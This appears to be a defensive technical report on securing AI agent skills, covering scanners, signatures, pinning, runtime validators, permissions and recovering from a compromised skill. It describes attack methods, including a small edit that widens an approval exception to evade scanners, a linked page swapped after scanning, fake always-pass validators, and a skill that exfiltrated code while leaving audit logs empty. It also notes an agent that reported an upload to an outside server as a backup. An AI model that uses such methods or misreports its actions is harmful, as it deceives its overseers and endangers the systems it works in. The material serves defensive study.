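None of these studies tested a scanner on an institution's altered procedure. The closest dataset in Yang and colleagues' study is *Skill-Inject*, which adds harmful lines to legitimate skills. Cisco's rules alone caught none of its 100 malicious examples, but adding Qwen3.6 raised the detection rate to 85%. An altered procedure may not contain such added lines, which could make it harder to detect.

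Small edits can defeat a scanner that has learned what malicious skills generally look like. In one test by Huang and colleagues, benign and malicious skills came from the same template and differed only in their commands. The benign versions checked free disk space, while the malicious ones deleted files. Their trained model flagged all 90 benign and all 90 malicious versions. GPT-5.5, which read the commands, flagged none of the benign versions.

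The five-word deletion in the invented payments skill leaves every command the same, so reading the commands wouldn't reveal it. A rule-based scanner that accepted the original would find no new pattern to match. A sandbox would record the agent taking a key from PayVault and releasing the software, but both actions are permitted and involve only approved places. A language model might flag the single approval, but many companies release software with one approval, so the rule alone doesn't indicate malice.

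Some scanners compare a skill's behaviour with its purpose, which is the right approach for most public skills. SKILLLITE, built by Ou and colleagues, infers a skill's goal from SKILL.md and lists the capabilities that goal should require. For example, using the network and running commands would be normal for a deployment skill but suspicious for one that processes documents. This should reduce false alarms on deployment skills, but an attacker who edits SKILL.md also changes the description SKILLLITE uses to judge the skill.

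The missing information is the company's rule that ordinary payments releases need two approvals, which a scanner can apply only if someone supplies it. Ou and colleagues include "applicable security policies" in their language model's input, so a company could in principle add its own. Their experiments used public test collections and don't show how well this would work. Someone would also have to write down each rule and its legitimate exceptions precisely enough for a scanner to apply them.

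Sending internal skills and policies to an outside scanning service would disclose the procedures the institution wants to protect. Local scanning avoids this and isn't necessarily less accurate. In Yang and colleagues' main test, skill-vetter got its best overall result with Qwen3.6, which they ran on their own hardware. SKILLLITE uses compact models to avoid the same disclosure, and took about 27 seconds per skill on *MalSkillBench*.

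As with validators, the institution would also need to keep the policy where people who can edit the skills can't change it.

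## What can provenance checks establish?

Provenance checks can show who published a skill, how the publisher produced it, and whether anyone has changed it since publication, but not whether its instructions are correct. An altered payments skill would pass all of these checks if someone authorized to approve changes had approved it.

Each question needs its own kind of evidence:

| Question | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
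|---|---|---|
| Who published the skill? | A digital signature, or proof that an authorised workflow released it | The publisher may be dishonest, or someone may have stolen their key |
| Has it changed? | A cryptographic hash from a trusted source | The original may have been harmful |
| How was it built? | A build attestation | The source material may have been false |
| Are its instructions right? | Review by someone who knows the institution's rules | The reviewer may miss something |

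### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common one, has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. Deleting five words from the payments skill would change its digest completely, even if no reader noticed the deletion.

A skill is a folder, so the hash has to cover every file in it. For skills in a project, the Skills CLI (the program that installs skills from skills.sh) sorts the files and hashes each one's path and contents, so renaming a file also changes the hash.

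A matching digest shows only that two copies are the same. An attacker who controls the place that publishes both the skill and its digest can replace them together. Signatures make this harder. The publisher keeps a private key sk, gives out a public key pk, and computes a signature σ = Sign(sk, h) from the digest h. Anyone can then check the signature with Verify(pk, h, σ). An attacker who changes the skill also changes h, so they need sk to produce a valid signature.

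NVIDIA signs the skills in its catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature is a separate file that covers the rest of the folder, and strict verification should fail if someone has added a file since signing. An optional setting allows unsigned additions, but NVIDIA recommends strict checks for production. The company also warns that signing doesn't prove a skill is safe. It says it uses scanning to look for risky content and the signature to confirm that users receive what reviewers saw.

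Users also need a trustworthy copy of the public key. NVIDIA distributes its certificate through its public skills repository, so someone who controlled that repository might give a new user a false certificate along with a false skill. An institution can avoid this by checking the certificate once against a separate source and then keeping its own copy.

Private keys are also a liability, because people copy them, lose them and leave them in files. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a certificate that the signer gets by logging in and that lasts a few minutes. Trusted publishing removes another long-lived secret, the token that lets a program upload releases. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains that npm accepts a package only from the workflow its owner has named. Stealing a developer's files would no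 longer yield an upload token, but an attacker who could change that workflow, or the code it releases, could still publish.

npm has since tightened its defaults. For trusted publishers set up after 3 September 2026, the workflow can only stage a release, which then waits for a maintainer's approval, unless the owner also permits direct publishing.

### Pinning, logs and build attestations

To pin a skill, the institution records the hash of a version it has reviewed, and its agents accept only that version. They reject a new version even if it has a valid signature from the right publisher.

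The digest covers only what is in the folder, though. On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security registered "react-codeshift", one of the invented npm package names that skills had told agents to use. By then, copied skill files had spread the name to 237 GitHub repositories. His empty package began to receive downloads. Pinning one of those skills would have kept the command unchanged, but whoever registered the name could still have decided what the command installed.

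A transparency log is a public list of releases or signatures. Its operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without detection. Each new state of the log depends on the hashes of everything before it, so anyone who has kept an earlier state can check that a later one extends it. The Go programming language has such a log for its packages. If a registry sent one customer a different file under the same version number, that customer's software would detect that the file's digest didn't match the one in the log.

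Logs also help publishers discover stolen keys. If the payments team saw a signature in the log that it hadn't made, it would know someone else was using its key. However, the log doesn't stop a release signed with a stolen key, and it helps only if somebody is watching it. A public log would also reveal the names of an institution's skills and how often it changes them, so a private registry would probably want a private log.

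A build attestation is a signed record of how an artefact was built. It might state that a particular workflow built a package with a given digest from a particular commit in a particular repository. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades such evidence, with higher levels for builds that are harder to tamper with.

An attestation adds little to the commit history when someone typed the skill into a repository, because there is little to build. It would be more useful for a plugin with compiled programs or a skill that software drafted. If a service had learned the payments skill from records of past releases, the attestation could list those records and any notes attached to them. An investigator could then trace a wrong rule to the evidence behind it, although the attestation would not have kept the rule out.

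### A procedure for loading signed skills

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a full procedure for deciding whether an agent may load a skill. Its main principle is that a skill remains untrusted code until someone has verified it, even if it has a valid signature. The proposal draws on open-source software from Metere's company, Enclawed.

Metere defines a skill as Skill = (M, content, σ), where M is a manifest and σ is a signature over both the manifest and the content. The manifest contains a classification label, the capabilities the skill needs, the signer, a version number and a verification level. Current SKILL.md conventions have no equivalent of the verification level, so an institution would have to add it.

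The institution also keeps a list of trusted signers, with each one's public key and the most sensitive label they may sign. It locks this list before the agent's software reads any outside input. The software then takes each skill through seven steps:

1. It reads the manifest and rejects it if a field is missing or unfamiliar.
2. It looks up the signer and rejects the skill if they aren't on the list.
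3. It checks the signature.
4. It checks that the skill's label is within the signer's clearance. Someone cleared to sign onboarding guides can't sign a restricted payments skill.
5. It checks that the label is within the clearance of the person running the agent.
6. It checks that the signer has the authority to grant the verification level in the manifest. A skill with no stated level counts as unverified.
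7. It registers the skill's capabilities with a gate, the part of the software that will check the agent's actions.

If any step fails, the software refuses to load the skill and records the reason. The agent can't alter a loaded skill or raise its verification level during the session. Version numbers only go up, so once the software has encountered a newer version, an attacker can't make it accept an old signed one with a fault that the institution has since fixed.

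The fifth step also limits disclosure, because a user can't extract a skill that the agent never loaded. For example, an employee outside the payments team couldn't learn where the emergency key is by questioning their own agent.

A digest gives no protection if the installer proceeds when the check fails, and the need to refuse is easy to overlook. OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp*, a security advisory, records that OpenClaw up to version 2026.4.1 could install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing the integrity data that came with them. Version 2026.4.8 fixed this. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42428* (2026) dates the disclosure to 9 April, two months after ClawHavoc.

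Strict refusal can also block legitimate skills. An expired certificate or a mistake in a manifest could stop an incident playbook from loading during an outage. An institution that adopts this procedure should therefore test in advance whether its emergency skills load.

### Verification levels

Metere's levels determine which irreversible actions, such as sending a message or deleting a remote file, the agent can take without asking. They don't apply to reversible actions, because the software can undo those.

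| Level | What it requires | Treatment of irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Each one needs approval |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its declared capabilities | Declared ones go ahead automatically; others need approval |
| Tested | The skill has also passed an adversarial test | The same, with a running check of the log against what changed |
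| Formal | A machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | The same as "tested" |

The argument for levels is that people who must approve everything soon approve without reading. If the software asks only about actions that nobody has vouched for, each request is more likely to get some attention. Metere also allows an institution to answer the requests with a fixed written policy instead of a person.

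The adversarial test compares the agent's log with what happened. Let D be the changes observed in a set of files, and S the actions that the log records as approved and carried out. Each change or action is reduced to an operation and its target. A run passes if D = S. A deletion made without permission would appear only in D, while a logged deletion that never happened would appear only in S.

Metere reports no false alarms and no missed faults in 27,000 simulated runs. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the four kinds of fault Metere planted each make D and S differ by definition. The gate also approved every irreversible request in these runs, so an agent could have deleted every file and passed, provided the log recorded each deletion. The test therefore shows that the log is accurate, which is useful to an investigator, but not that the actions were right. Metere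 acknowledges that writing the wrong content to an approved target also passes.

A second experiment used ten families of language models to generate 9,724 harmful and harmless messages. The open-source software blocked 76.3% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. The full version blocked 80.2% but also stopped 0.6% of the harmless ones. According to Metere, the misses were cases where the model failed to produce a real attack. Both experiments tested the gate rather than a collection of actual skills, so there is still no measure of how often signers would vouch for a skill they shouldn't.

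### Formal verification and proofs

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that every possible run of a program has some property, whereas testing shows this only for the runs someone tried. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, applies formal verification to a skill's access to resources. It ranks access in four levels (none, read, write and administer) and estimates the highest level the skill could need for each resource. The skill is safe in this sense if no estimate exceeds the level the skill declares for that resource. When the estimate is uncertain, the method should assume the higher level, so it may reject a harmless skill but should not pass one that exceeds its declared access.

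Bhardwaj proves this guarantee for a model of skills, and it applies to real skills only as far as the model fits them. The method suits scripts because programming languages have exact rules. But most of a typical SKILL.md is prose, and nobody has exact rules for what a language model will do after reading it.

The practical results are good, but they don't yet show that the formal part adds much. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 96.15%. Those figures imply that it missed 20 of the malicious skills. Bhardwaj also reports that the information-flow analysis found no malicious skill that simple pattern matching had missed. Bhardwaj claims the opposite in the paper's introduction, but the negative result is more specific and probably the one to believe.

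With proof-carrying skills, the author would attach a proof that the skill obeys a stated policy, and the recipient would run a small program to check it. The author would do more of the work, because finding a proof can be hard while checking one is quick. The recipient doesn't have to trust the author, because a false proof fails the check. Researchers developed this idea for ordinary programs in the 1990s.

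For skills, it remains largely a proposal. Metere's formal level, which he calls aspirational, would need a proof of this kind. SkillFortify comes closest. Bhardwaj reports that it issues a machine-checkable certificate for each skill that passes, but he leaves signing to a later version. Another project, SkillLedger, advertises Sigstore signing, build provenance and a transparency log for skills from many products. However, it wrongly claims that attackers silently swapped 341 existing skills on ClawHub, when ClawHavoc consisted mainly of new uploads. An institution should test SkillLedger's advertised features before relying on them.

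Either kind of proof requires someone to specify what should be proved. An analysis might establish that the payments skill uses only PayVault and the release tool, but this is true both before and after the five-word deletion. To detect the deletion, as with scanners, someone would first have to write down the two-approval rule.

### Four attacks on the payments skill

The table shows the result each check would give. For the last case, suppose line 6 of the skill also linked to a page on handling failed releases.

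| Case | Pinned hash | Signature | Transparency log | Build attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the file after review | Blocks it | Blocks it | Has no entry for the altered copy | Does not match the altered copy |
| A thief signs a new version with the payments team's key | Blocks it until someone accepts the new version | Passes | Records a signature the team didn't make | Is missing, unless the thief can also use the build service |
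| An insider merges the malicious edit | Blocks it until someone accepts the new version | Passes | Records an ordinary release | Passes, and identifies the commit |
| Someone changes the linked page | Passes | Passes | Has no entry for the page | Passes |

An altered file is the easiest case for provenance checks, but the check has to run after the alteration. A check at installation catches a change made in the registry or on the way to the user. If malware edits the skill on an engineer's laptop a week later, only a check each time the agent loads the skill can catch the change.

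Metere leaves stolen signing keys out of the threat model. The clearance limits would still limit the damage from some thefts, since a key for onboarding guides couldn't sign the payments skill. The payments team's own key could, so an institution might require two signatures from people who keep their keys separately. After a stolen key is cancelled, legitimate skills that relied on it need new signatures. Metere also lists removing a skill from a running session when its signer is no longer trusted as an open problem.

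Provenance can make the insider's edit easier to investigate, because the record shows which version introduced it and who signed that version, but it can't prevent the edit if reviewers accept it. A signature could also prove that the risk team agreed to a change that widens an exception, though this is useful only if the team reads changes before signing them.

Under Metere's scheme, the edited skill would lose its earlier verification, and a trusted signer would have to vouch for the new version. Its capabilities are unchanged, so a signer who checked only those would have no reason to object. The agent could then release software with one approval, and the gate would not prompt anyone.

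### The AIR test

Air Security (AIR) tested the case of the changed page in June 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the firm made its skill look trustworthy by getting it added to a repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 GitHub stars. The skill, "brand-landingpage", supposedly built web pages with Google's design tool Stitch, and the repository's owner merged it within days of AIR proposing it. A user who looked at the stars would have seen the repository's reputation, not that of AIR, which wrote the skill.

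The linked page's domain included the product's name but belonged to AIR. The page led to the genuine Stitch documentation while scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and skills.sh checked the skill. The later version told agents to download and run a script, which only sent the user's email address to AIR.

AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000 agents and for the claims that some were on corporate accounts and that it could have taken full control of them all. Nobody has confirmed any of this, and AIR had a commercial reason to make the danger look large because it was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills. The method doesn't depend on the number. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the public repository and found the skill still there in September.

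Hoppe also explains why reading the file would not have helped much. The skill instructed the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative, install the software if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Apart from the address, which was wrong, an honest author might write all of that for a new tool that changes often.

At least one automated review checked the address but misidentified the page's publisher. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit from 23 April of a skill with the same name and link, rated the skill safe and described the domain as the vendor's. Comparing the domain with Google's real address for Stitch would have exposed the test before AIR changed anything.

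That comparison wouldn't protect the payments skill, because its link would lead to a genuine internal page. The company could copy the page's text into the skill folder, so that the hash and signature cover it and any change needs a new review. It would then have to keep the copy up to date. If the agent has to read the live page, the company can restrict who edits it as strictly as it restricts who edits the skill.

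### What registries and products check today

ClawHub offers more provenance than it did during ClawHavoc. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each publication creates an immutable version record. OpenClaw's command-line tool records digests when it installs a skill. As of October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the tool won't update a skill whose installed files no longer match those digests unless the user forces the change. OpenClaw explains that users of ClawHub's own tool can also pin a skill so that updates skip it.

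ClawHub also attaches a Skill Card to each published skill, listing its publisher, source, abilities and scan results. OpenClaw says that ClawHub verifies these details instead of copying them from the publisher. Publishers can't tag their own skills with topics such as "verified" or "official", which OpenClaw reserves. OpenClaw also describes trusted publishing through GitHub for plugin packages, much like npm's.

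These checks mostly depend on trusting ClawHub. When a user asks the tool to verify a skill, ClawHub's server makes the decision, so someone who controlled the server could approve a malicious skill. The tool refuses community releases that ClawHub has marked as malicious or blocked. For those that need review, it prints a link to the audit and continues. Skills from official publishers bypass this check, so an official publisher's account would be especially useful to a thief. Institutions can add their own installation policy, which users can't override when it blocks a skill.

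The skills.sh installer records less information. In April 2026, its lock file listed each installed skill's source repository and a hash of the skill's folder. The documentation shows no field for a signature or for a commit identifier, which specifies one exact state of a repository. The makers of skiletto, another installer, note that their tool has to pin the newest version of each skill when it imports these records, because the records don't identify the version the user had.

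The Skills CLI uses its recorded hashes mainly to find updates. It sends each hash to a server, which compares it with the latest version on GitHub and reports any difference as an available update. During the skills.sh campaign, this check would presumably have offered the malicious guide as an update to people who had installed the harmless copy. Other tools already do better. For example, the installer in Astro's *docs/lockfile* records the commit and marks each skill as pinned or automatically updated, so a team can see which ones may change.

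Registries that identify skills by their GitHub location also depend on GitHub's rules for names and accounts. *From Capability to Vulnerability* (2026) examined 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and from GitHub, and found weaknesses in the distribution platforms that let attackers take over existing skills. A familiar name is therefore weak evidence that the same person still controls the skill.

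The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, mainly checks names. A publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or web domain before using a name based on it. The registry stores only descriptions of servers, and their code is hosted on npm, PyPI and similar services. Protection against altered code therefore depends largely on those services and on the software that installs the code.

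Claude Code lets the owner of a plugin marketplace pin a plugin to one commit. The shared skill format has no standard field for a signature, so a product that doesn't look for signatures can load a signed skill without checking it. NVIDIA's users, for example, have to install a separate verifier and run it themselves or add it to their release process. An institution with a private registry is in a better position than a public registry because it can choose the software on its engineers' machines and require the check.

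### What pinning costs

Pinning a version blocks useful updates as well as harmful ones. Some package managers offer a compromise called a cooldown, which ignores a new version for a day or more after its release. If defenders need time T to find and remove a harmful version, a cooldown of length d shortens the period in which users can receive it from T to max(0, T − d). It also delays security fixes by d.

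The skills.sh campaign shows how much depends on T. A three-day cooldown would have fully protected users from the attacker's two PyPI packages, which researchers found within two hours. But it would have left users exposed to the harmful guide for 18 of the roughly 21 days it stayed up. A cooldown works when someone else is looking for the problem in the meantime, and in a private registry, often only the institution's own staff are looking.

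An indefinite pin would have worked better for an institution that installed the harmless skills on 5 July, since its agents would never have received the guide. But an institution that first installed them on 12 July would have pinned the malicious version, and its agents would have kept using it after the registry removed it, unless the institution could override the pin.

Delaying updates is risky when a collection changes often. At Yahoo's early rate of about 36 sets of changes a month, an engineer who fell a month behind could easily miss a correction to a security rule. Reviewing each set of changes a second time before updating the pinned version would add more than one review a day.

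An institution could reasonably pin outside skills to their current version until someone has reviewed the new one, and update the pins on its own skills automatically once reviewers have approved a change. This keeps staff up to date and stops anyone from adding a file that skipped review. It would also deliver an insider's malicious edit to every agent within hours if reviewers approved it.

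## How can an institution contain and undo a compromise?

An institution can contain a bad skill by enforcing its rules in systems that the skill's text can't change, such as the credential store, the network and the release system. Undoing the damage is harder, because deleting a skill from the registry leaves installed copies working. Researchers have tried a few of these measures on a small scale, but most are still only advice.

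### Limits outside the skill

A skill acts with the rights of the agent that loads it, so an institution can limit every skill at once by limiting the agent. Suppose the invented payments company gave its release agent its own account instead of letting it use an engineer's. That account could fetch the ordinary release key from PayVault. PayVault would issue the emergency key only after checking the company's incident system for an open major incident, and the key would expire after an hour. If no major incident were open, PayVault would refuse the agent's request for the emergency key, regardless of the skill's instructions.

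The refusals would also help reveal the attack. Nobody should need the emergency key outside an incident, so several refused requests in one morning would suggest that someone had changed the agents' instructions.

Network restrictions work against other attacks. Li and colleagues suggest blocking connections to any domain that a skill doesn't declare. The institution should write the list of permitted domains itself, because an attacker who can edit a skill can also edit its declarations. Li and colleagues also recommend running scripts in isolated containers, but note that this doesn't suit skills that must read and write files throughout a project. Neither measure would stop the altered payments skill, which contacts only PayVault and the release system.

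When an action is irreversible, a person should approve it in the system that carries it out, not in the conversation with the agent. Otherwise the person may rely on the agent's description, which can be wrong. In the October 2025 demonstration, Claude Code reported an upload to an outside server as a backup. A release system can use its own records to show the approver the code changes, the approvals so far and any open incident. Since people stop reading requests when they get too many, an institution should probably reserve this step for a few actions, such as changing production systems or moving money.

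| Measure | Effect on the altered payments skill | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The credential store checks for an open incident | Blocks the emergency key | Advice |
| The release system counts approvals | Blocks the release | Advice |
| A person approves in the release system | Works if the person notices that an approval is missing | Metere tested a gate for such requests in simulations, but it approved all of them automatically |
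| The network allows only approved addresses | None | Blocked the upload in the 2025 demonstration, until the researchers put a password in a link |
| The agent reads a written company policy | May not stop it | In *Skill-Inject*, agents still carried out 26.1% of prohibited actions |

### Rules carried inside the skill

Bakal instead attaches permissions, approval rules, logging requirements and validators to each skill. For example, a skill for rotating database credentials declares that it can write to the secrets manager and read the service registry, and it excludes application data. In this design, the agent's software rejects any call outside that scope, even one the agent's account would allow.

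Putting a skill's rules in its own file lets an agent read them before it starts, so it can plan a permitted route instead of being refused halfway through. The rules stay with the skill in every product that loads it, and a workflow that combines several skills inherits all their rules. Reviewers can also see a step and its limits together.

But someone who can edit the skill could also widen its permissions, remove an approval or reduce the logging that investigators would later need. They might even reduce supervision by adding validators. In Bakal's design, a skill whose rules all have validators can run without a person, while a skill with no validators needs full human oversight. An attacker could add validators that always pass, so that the skill looks better controlled but gets less attention. Skills can also earn more autonomy through a record of successful runs, which the altered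 payments skill would build quickly because its releases work.

Bakal compares combining validated skills to type safety in programming, where parts that each follow the rules make a program that follows them too. The comparison fails when a skill's author is hostile, because the author writes both the steps and the checks on them, while a programmer can't edit the rules a compiler applies.

Bakal objects only to relying entirely on an external policy engine. An institution can therefore enforce each rule in another system and keep a copy in the skill for the agent to use in planning. If the two copies differ, the enforced one should apply, and someone should find out why they differ.

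### Where a validator has to run

Bakal describes validators that run before, during or after an action. The example deployment skill uses all three. Its scripts check the release window and test results before the release, then monitor whether it affects only one service. Afterwards, they confirm that the service is healthy and that engineers can still roll it back. Bakal's design keeps these scripts under version control alongside the skills.

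Moving the scripts to a protected repository would help, but the protection would be incomplete if the agent ran them only because of an instruction in the skill.

| Where the check runs | Can someone who edits the skill change it? | Can they avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the skill's own folder | Yes | Yes |
| In a protected repository, when the skill calls for it | No | Yes, by deleting the call |
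| In the agent's software, before every action of a certain kind | No | Possibly, by reaching the same resource through a shell command |
| In PayVault or the release system | No | Only if there is another route to production |

A validator must apply the right rule as well as run in the right place. The script on line 6 of the payments skill confirms that an approval is on record, but it doesn't count approvals or check for an incident. A better check would look up the incident directly rather than accept an incident number from the agent, because an attacker could supply an old one. An attacker able to declare a false incident could still open the emergency route, so each declaration should also alert the risk team.

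Timing matters as well. A check after the release can trigger a rollback, but by then the new version may have processed payments.

Not all of Yahoo's 87 skills have validators. Bakal says many procedures are interactive or have results that a script can't easily verify, so Yahoo relies on review and the hardening skills for those. The project's main work in progress is adding more validators. An institution with limited time could start with the skills that reach credentials, money or production systems, and build the checks into those systems.

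### What Yahoo's review can miss

Bakal names four of the 24 criteria in Yahoo's review: correct steps, complete citations, validators where they apply, and explicit links to the skills that should follow.

The altered payments skill could meet all four. Its steps still release the software, its citations are unchanged, its final script is still there, and it still links to the same skills. The review would be more likely to catch an edit that deleted the script or dropped a link to a hardening skill, because a reviewer can see that a required part is missing.

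These four criteria test whether a skill is accurate and complete, which is what an organisation needs when its authors are honest but busy. They don't test whether an author has the authority to widen an exception. One of the other 20 criteria could cover that, but a reviewer would still have to recognise that deleting five words had widened an exception.

The company could make the change easier to see by testing the skill before merging. An agent would follow the old and new versions in a test environment where no incident is open and the second approver never answers. It would probably wait under the old version and ask for the emergency key under the new one. The test would need several runs because agents' behavior varies, and someone would have to write a separate test for each exception. Nobody appears to have tried this on a company's skills, but it addresses the weakness that the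 criteria leave open.

### Setting permissions from a capability profile

An institution has to know what each skill needs before it can give an agent narrow rights. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) estimated these needs for 6,309 skills on ClawHub and SkillsMP. A language model read every file in each skill and listed the capabilities it found evidence for, and an agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox.

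| Capability | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | About 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Reaching credentials | 13% |
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |

These figures describe what a skill could do, not whether it is malicious. Pandey and colleagues found 1,306 skills with high or critical exposure and no sign of bad intent, and 315 with the same exposure and a suspicious or malicious verdict. A registry that screens only for malice would therefore pass most of the skills that could do serious damage if someone altered them later.

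An institution could use such a profile to decide which agents get which rights. If a private collection of 87 skills had the same proportions, only about 11 would need credentials, and agents could run the other 76 without any. More skills would probably need credentials in a collection like Yahoo's, which concentrates on cloud services and deployment. The institution could also look closely at skills with dangerous combinations of capabilities. In the public sample, 397 skills could both access credentials and send data out, and 628 combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

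Shell access makes these limits harder to enforce than they appear in the table. An agent that can run shell commands can usually read files and use the network through them, so denying it a separate network tool achieves little, and the operating system or container has to enforce the limit. Agents also load several skills in one session. An agent with a payments skill and an onboarding skill may use the rights meant for one while following the other. Running sensitive skills in a separate session, with a separate account, would avoid this.

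A skill's own declarations are a poor substitute for a profile. Pandey and colleagues explain that in at least one major agent, the allowed-tools field doesn't block the tools it leaves out. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, 770 used the field. Of those 770 declarations, 22% were accurate, 59% omitted something the skill could do, and 39% listed something it didn't need (some did both). The format also has no way to declare access to credentials. An institution that admits an outside skill could remove this field and set the permissions itself.

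A test run also shows only some of what a skill can do. The sandbox recorded shell commands for about one skill in 12, although half the skills seemed able to use a shell. Some of the recorded activity may also have come from the test agent rather than the skills. Permissions based on one run would probably block legitimate work, while those based on reading the files might allow too much.

Pandey and colleagues propose that an independent assessor produce the profile and sign it for one exact version of a skill. They haven't built this or tested whether it leads to better permissions. Their company, Metano Labs, makes the scanner that produced the figures, and no outside group has evaluated the scanner. A profile wouldn't reveal the five-word deletion, because the deletion changes no capabilities.

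### Who may create, share and publish skills

Microsoft's business skills show how a product can separate these rights. They are written instructions for agents, stored in Dataverse, Microsoft's platform for business data. Microsoft describes them as a preview feature that isn't meant for production use, and says they contain no executable code. Attackers therefore can't use them to deliver code, but could still insert malicious instructions.

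| Role in Dataverse | Rights |
|---|---|
| Basic User | Create skills and use those that others share, but not publish to the whole environment |
| Environment Maker | Create and share skills, and manage their deployment between environments |
| System Administrator or System Customizer | The same as an Environment Maker |

A thief with a Basic User's account couldn't publish a poisoned skill to everyone. An Environment Maker's account would be much more useful to the thief, because that role can both write and share skills. The roles don't require a second person to approve what a maker shares, so an institution that wants such approval would have to arrange it separately.

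Yahoo distributes its skills from a code repository, which makes it easier to require a second reviewer. Engineers outside the maintaining team needed repository access, permission to take part in code review and several infrastructure rights before they could propose a change. As a result, most contributions came from the maintaining team. Bakal treats this as a problem, and Yahoo is working to make access easier.

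The restrictions also limited the number of accounts an attacker could use. Yahoo's design keeps each team's skills in a separate folder, which is a reasonable middle ground if the repository enforces the boundaries. A team could then correct its own skills without gaining permission to change the company-wide ones.

Withdrawing a skill should require different permissions from publishing one. Security staff on duty should be able to withdraw a harmful skill at night without waiting for its owner. But someone could misuse this power to disable a rollback skill during an outage, so the registry should notify the owner of each withdrawal and make it easy to reverse.

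### Keeping secrets and exceptions out of readable skills

Leaving out details that the agent doesn't need limits what a skill reveals and what an attacker can do by editing it. Lines 3 and 5 of the payments skill name two entries in PayVault and explain when one approval is enough. The company could replace both lines with a single instruction to ask a release service to release the new version. The service would fetch the key, apply the approval rule and return the result.

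A thief who copied the skill would then learn little more than the name of the service. An attacker who edited it couldn't lower the number of approvals the service requires. A script also couldn't print a key it never received, which matters because debugging output caused most of the accidental credential leaks that Chen and colleagues found.

Incident responders do need to know about the emergency route, so the company could describe it in a separate skill for them. Bakal's design allows rules on which agents can use a skill, based on the agent's identity, the environment, the time of day and whether an incident is open. Yahoo's keyword triggers help agents find the right skill but don't restrict access to it. The plugin also installs every file, so a restricted skill would have to be distributed separately.

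Unofficial workarounds are harder to handle. The owner of the control can approve the workaround as a formal exception with an end date, or fix the problem that made it necessary. If the company simply bans workarounds from skills, staff will probably keep them in private notes, where nobody reviews them.

These details remain in the repository's history after they are deleted from the current version, so the company should also change anything an attacker could still use, such as a leaked key or the conditions for using it.

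A release service moves details out of the skill and into software that someone has to build and protect, and an attacker might target that software instead. These suggestions follow from how skills work but are untested.

### Why deleting a skill doesn't recall it

Li and colleagues explain that a skill is a folder that users copy, and that an agent doesn't go back to the registry each time it uses one. The file format has no way to mark installed copies as withdrawn when the registry withdraws a skill. Jiang and colleagues count retirement as part of a skill's normal life, but retiring a skill from the registry has no effect on a laptop that already has the files.

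After Vercel and GitHub had removed the skills.sh campaign's malicious listings, Zenity Labs warned that copies of the instructions might remain in other repositories, in other catalogues and on users' machines. TechRadar reported that people who had installed the skills had to remove them by hand.

A central store makes it easier to recall a compromised skill. In Microsoft's design, agents search for a suitable business skill and retrieve its instructions at runtime, so a correction should reach every agent the next time it retrieves the skill, but a malicious edit would spread just as quickly.

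An institution that distributes skills as folders could check for withdrawn skills at the start of each session. Bakal thinks Yahoo's design should at least check automatically whether an engineer's copy is current, which it doesn't yet do. The institution would have to decide whether to load a skill when the check can't reach the registry. Loading it would let an attacker defeat a recall by blocking the connection, but refusing could leave engineers without their procedures during an outage.

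Li and colleagues also suggest asking users to reapprove a skill when its contents change by more than a set amount. This would catch a rewritten skill, but a five-word deletion could easily fall below the threshold.

### A recovery for the payments skill

Suppose that two weeks after the edit, the risk team counts 14 emergency releases, only two of them during a declared incident. Li and colleagues advise companies to prepare for a compromised skill as they would for a compromised software package, with an inventory and a response plan. The steps below are an untested proposal for applying that advice to the invented company.

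The company starts at PayVault, because a change there affects every copy of the skill. An administrator disables the emergency entry and sets up a manual alternative for real incidents. The security team suspends the account that made the edit, since a thief may be using it, and saves the altered files and the logs before cleanup.

The team then looks for installed copies. Exact copies have the same hash as the altered folder, and searching for the wording of line 5 can find places where someone has pasted it into another skill. The search should cover engineers' laptops, build servers, project folders and any other AI assistant that imports the collection. Yahoo has an opt-in system that logs which skills each engineer's sessions use. With similar records, the payments company would know whom to contact first, but it would miss everyone who hadn't opted in.

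Next, the agents have to stop loading the altered skill. Deleting it might not be enough, because an agent could then fall back on its general knowledge or find the same bad rule in the company's internal documents. It is safer to publish a new version under the same name, with instructions to stop and refer the user to the payments team. The company has to install this version on machines that don't update automatically and end any session that already has the old text in its context.

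The team should wait until then to revoke both release keys and issue new ones, because agents with the altered skill might fetch the new keys if it did this earlier. It should also revoke any other credentials that the skill, or the code released through it, could have exposed.

The team traces what happened by comparing PayVault's own records with the list of incidents. The agents' logs may be incomplete. Li and colleagues describe a February 2026 demonstration in which the security firm Mitiga published a skill that posed as a testing tool. Within four user interactions, the skill sent a developer's whole codebase to an outside server, and it left the audit log empty. Records from the network and the credential store are harder for a skill to affect. Zenity advised victims of the skills.sh campaign to search their logs of outgoing traffic, among other steps.

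That leaves 12 unexplained releases, and engineers who weren't involved in them should review the code in each. If one contains malicious code, reversing only that release won't be enough, because later versions probably include the same code. The company has to remove the malicious code from the source and build a new version, or return to the last version before the first bad release. It may also have to correct payments and inform customers.

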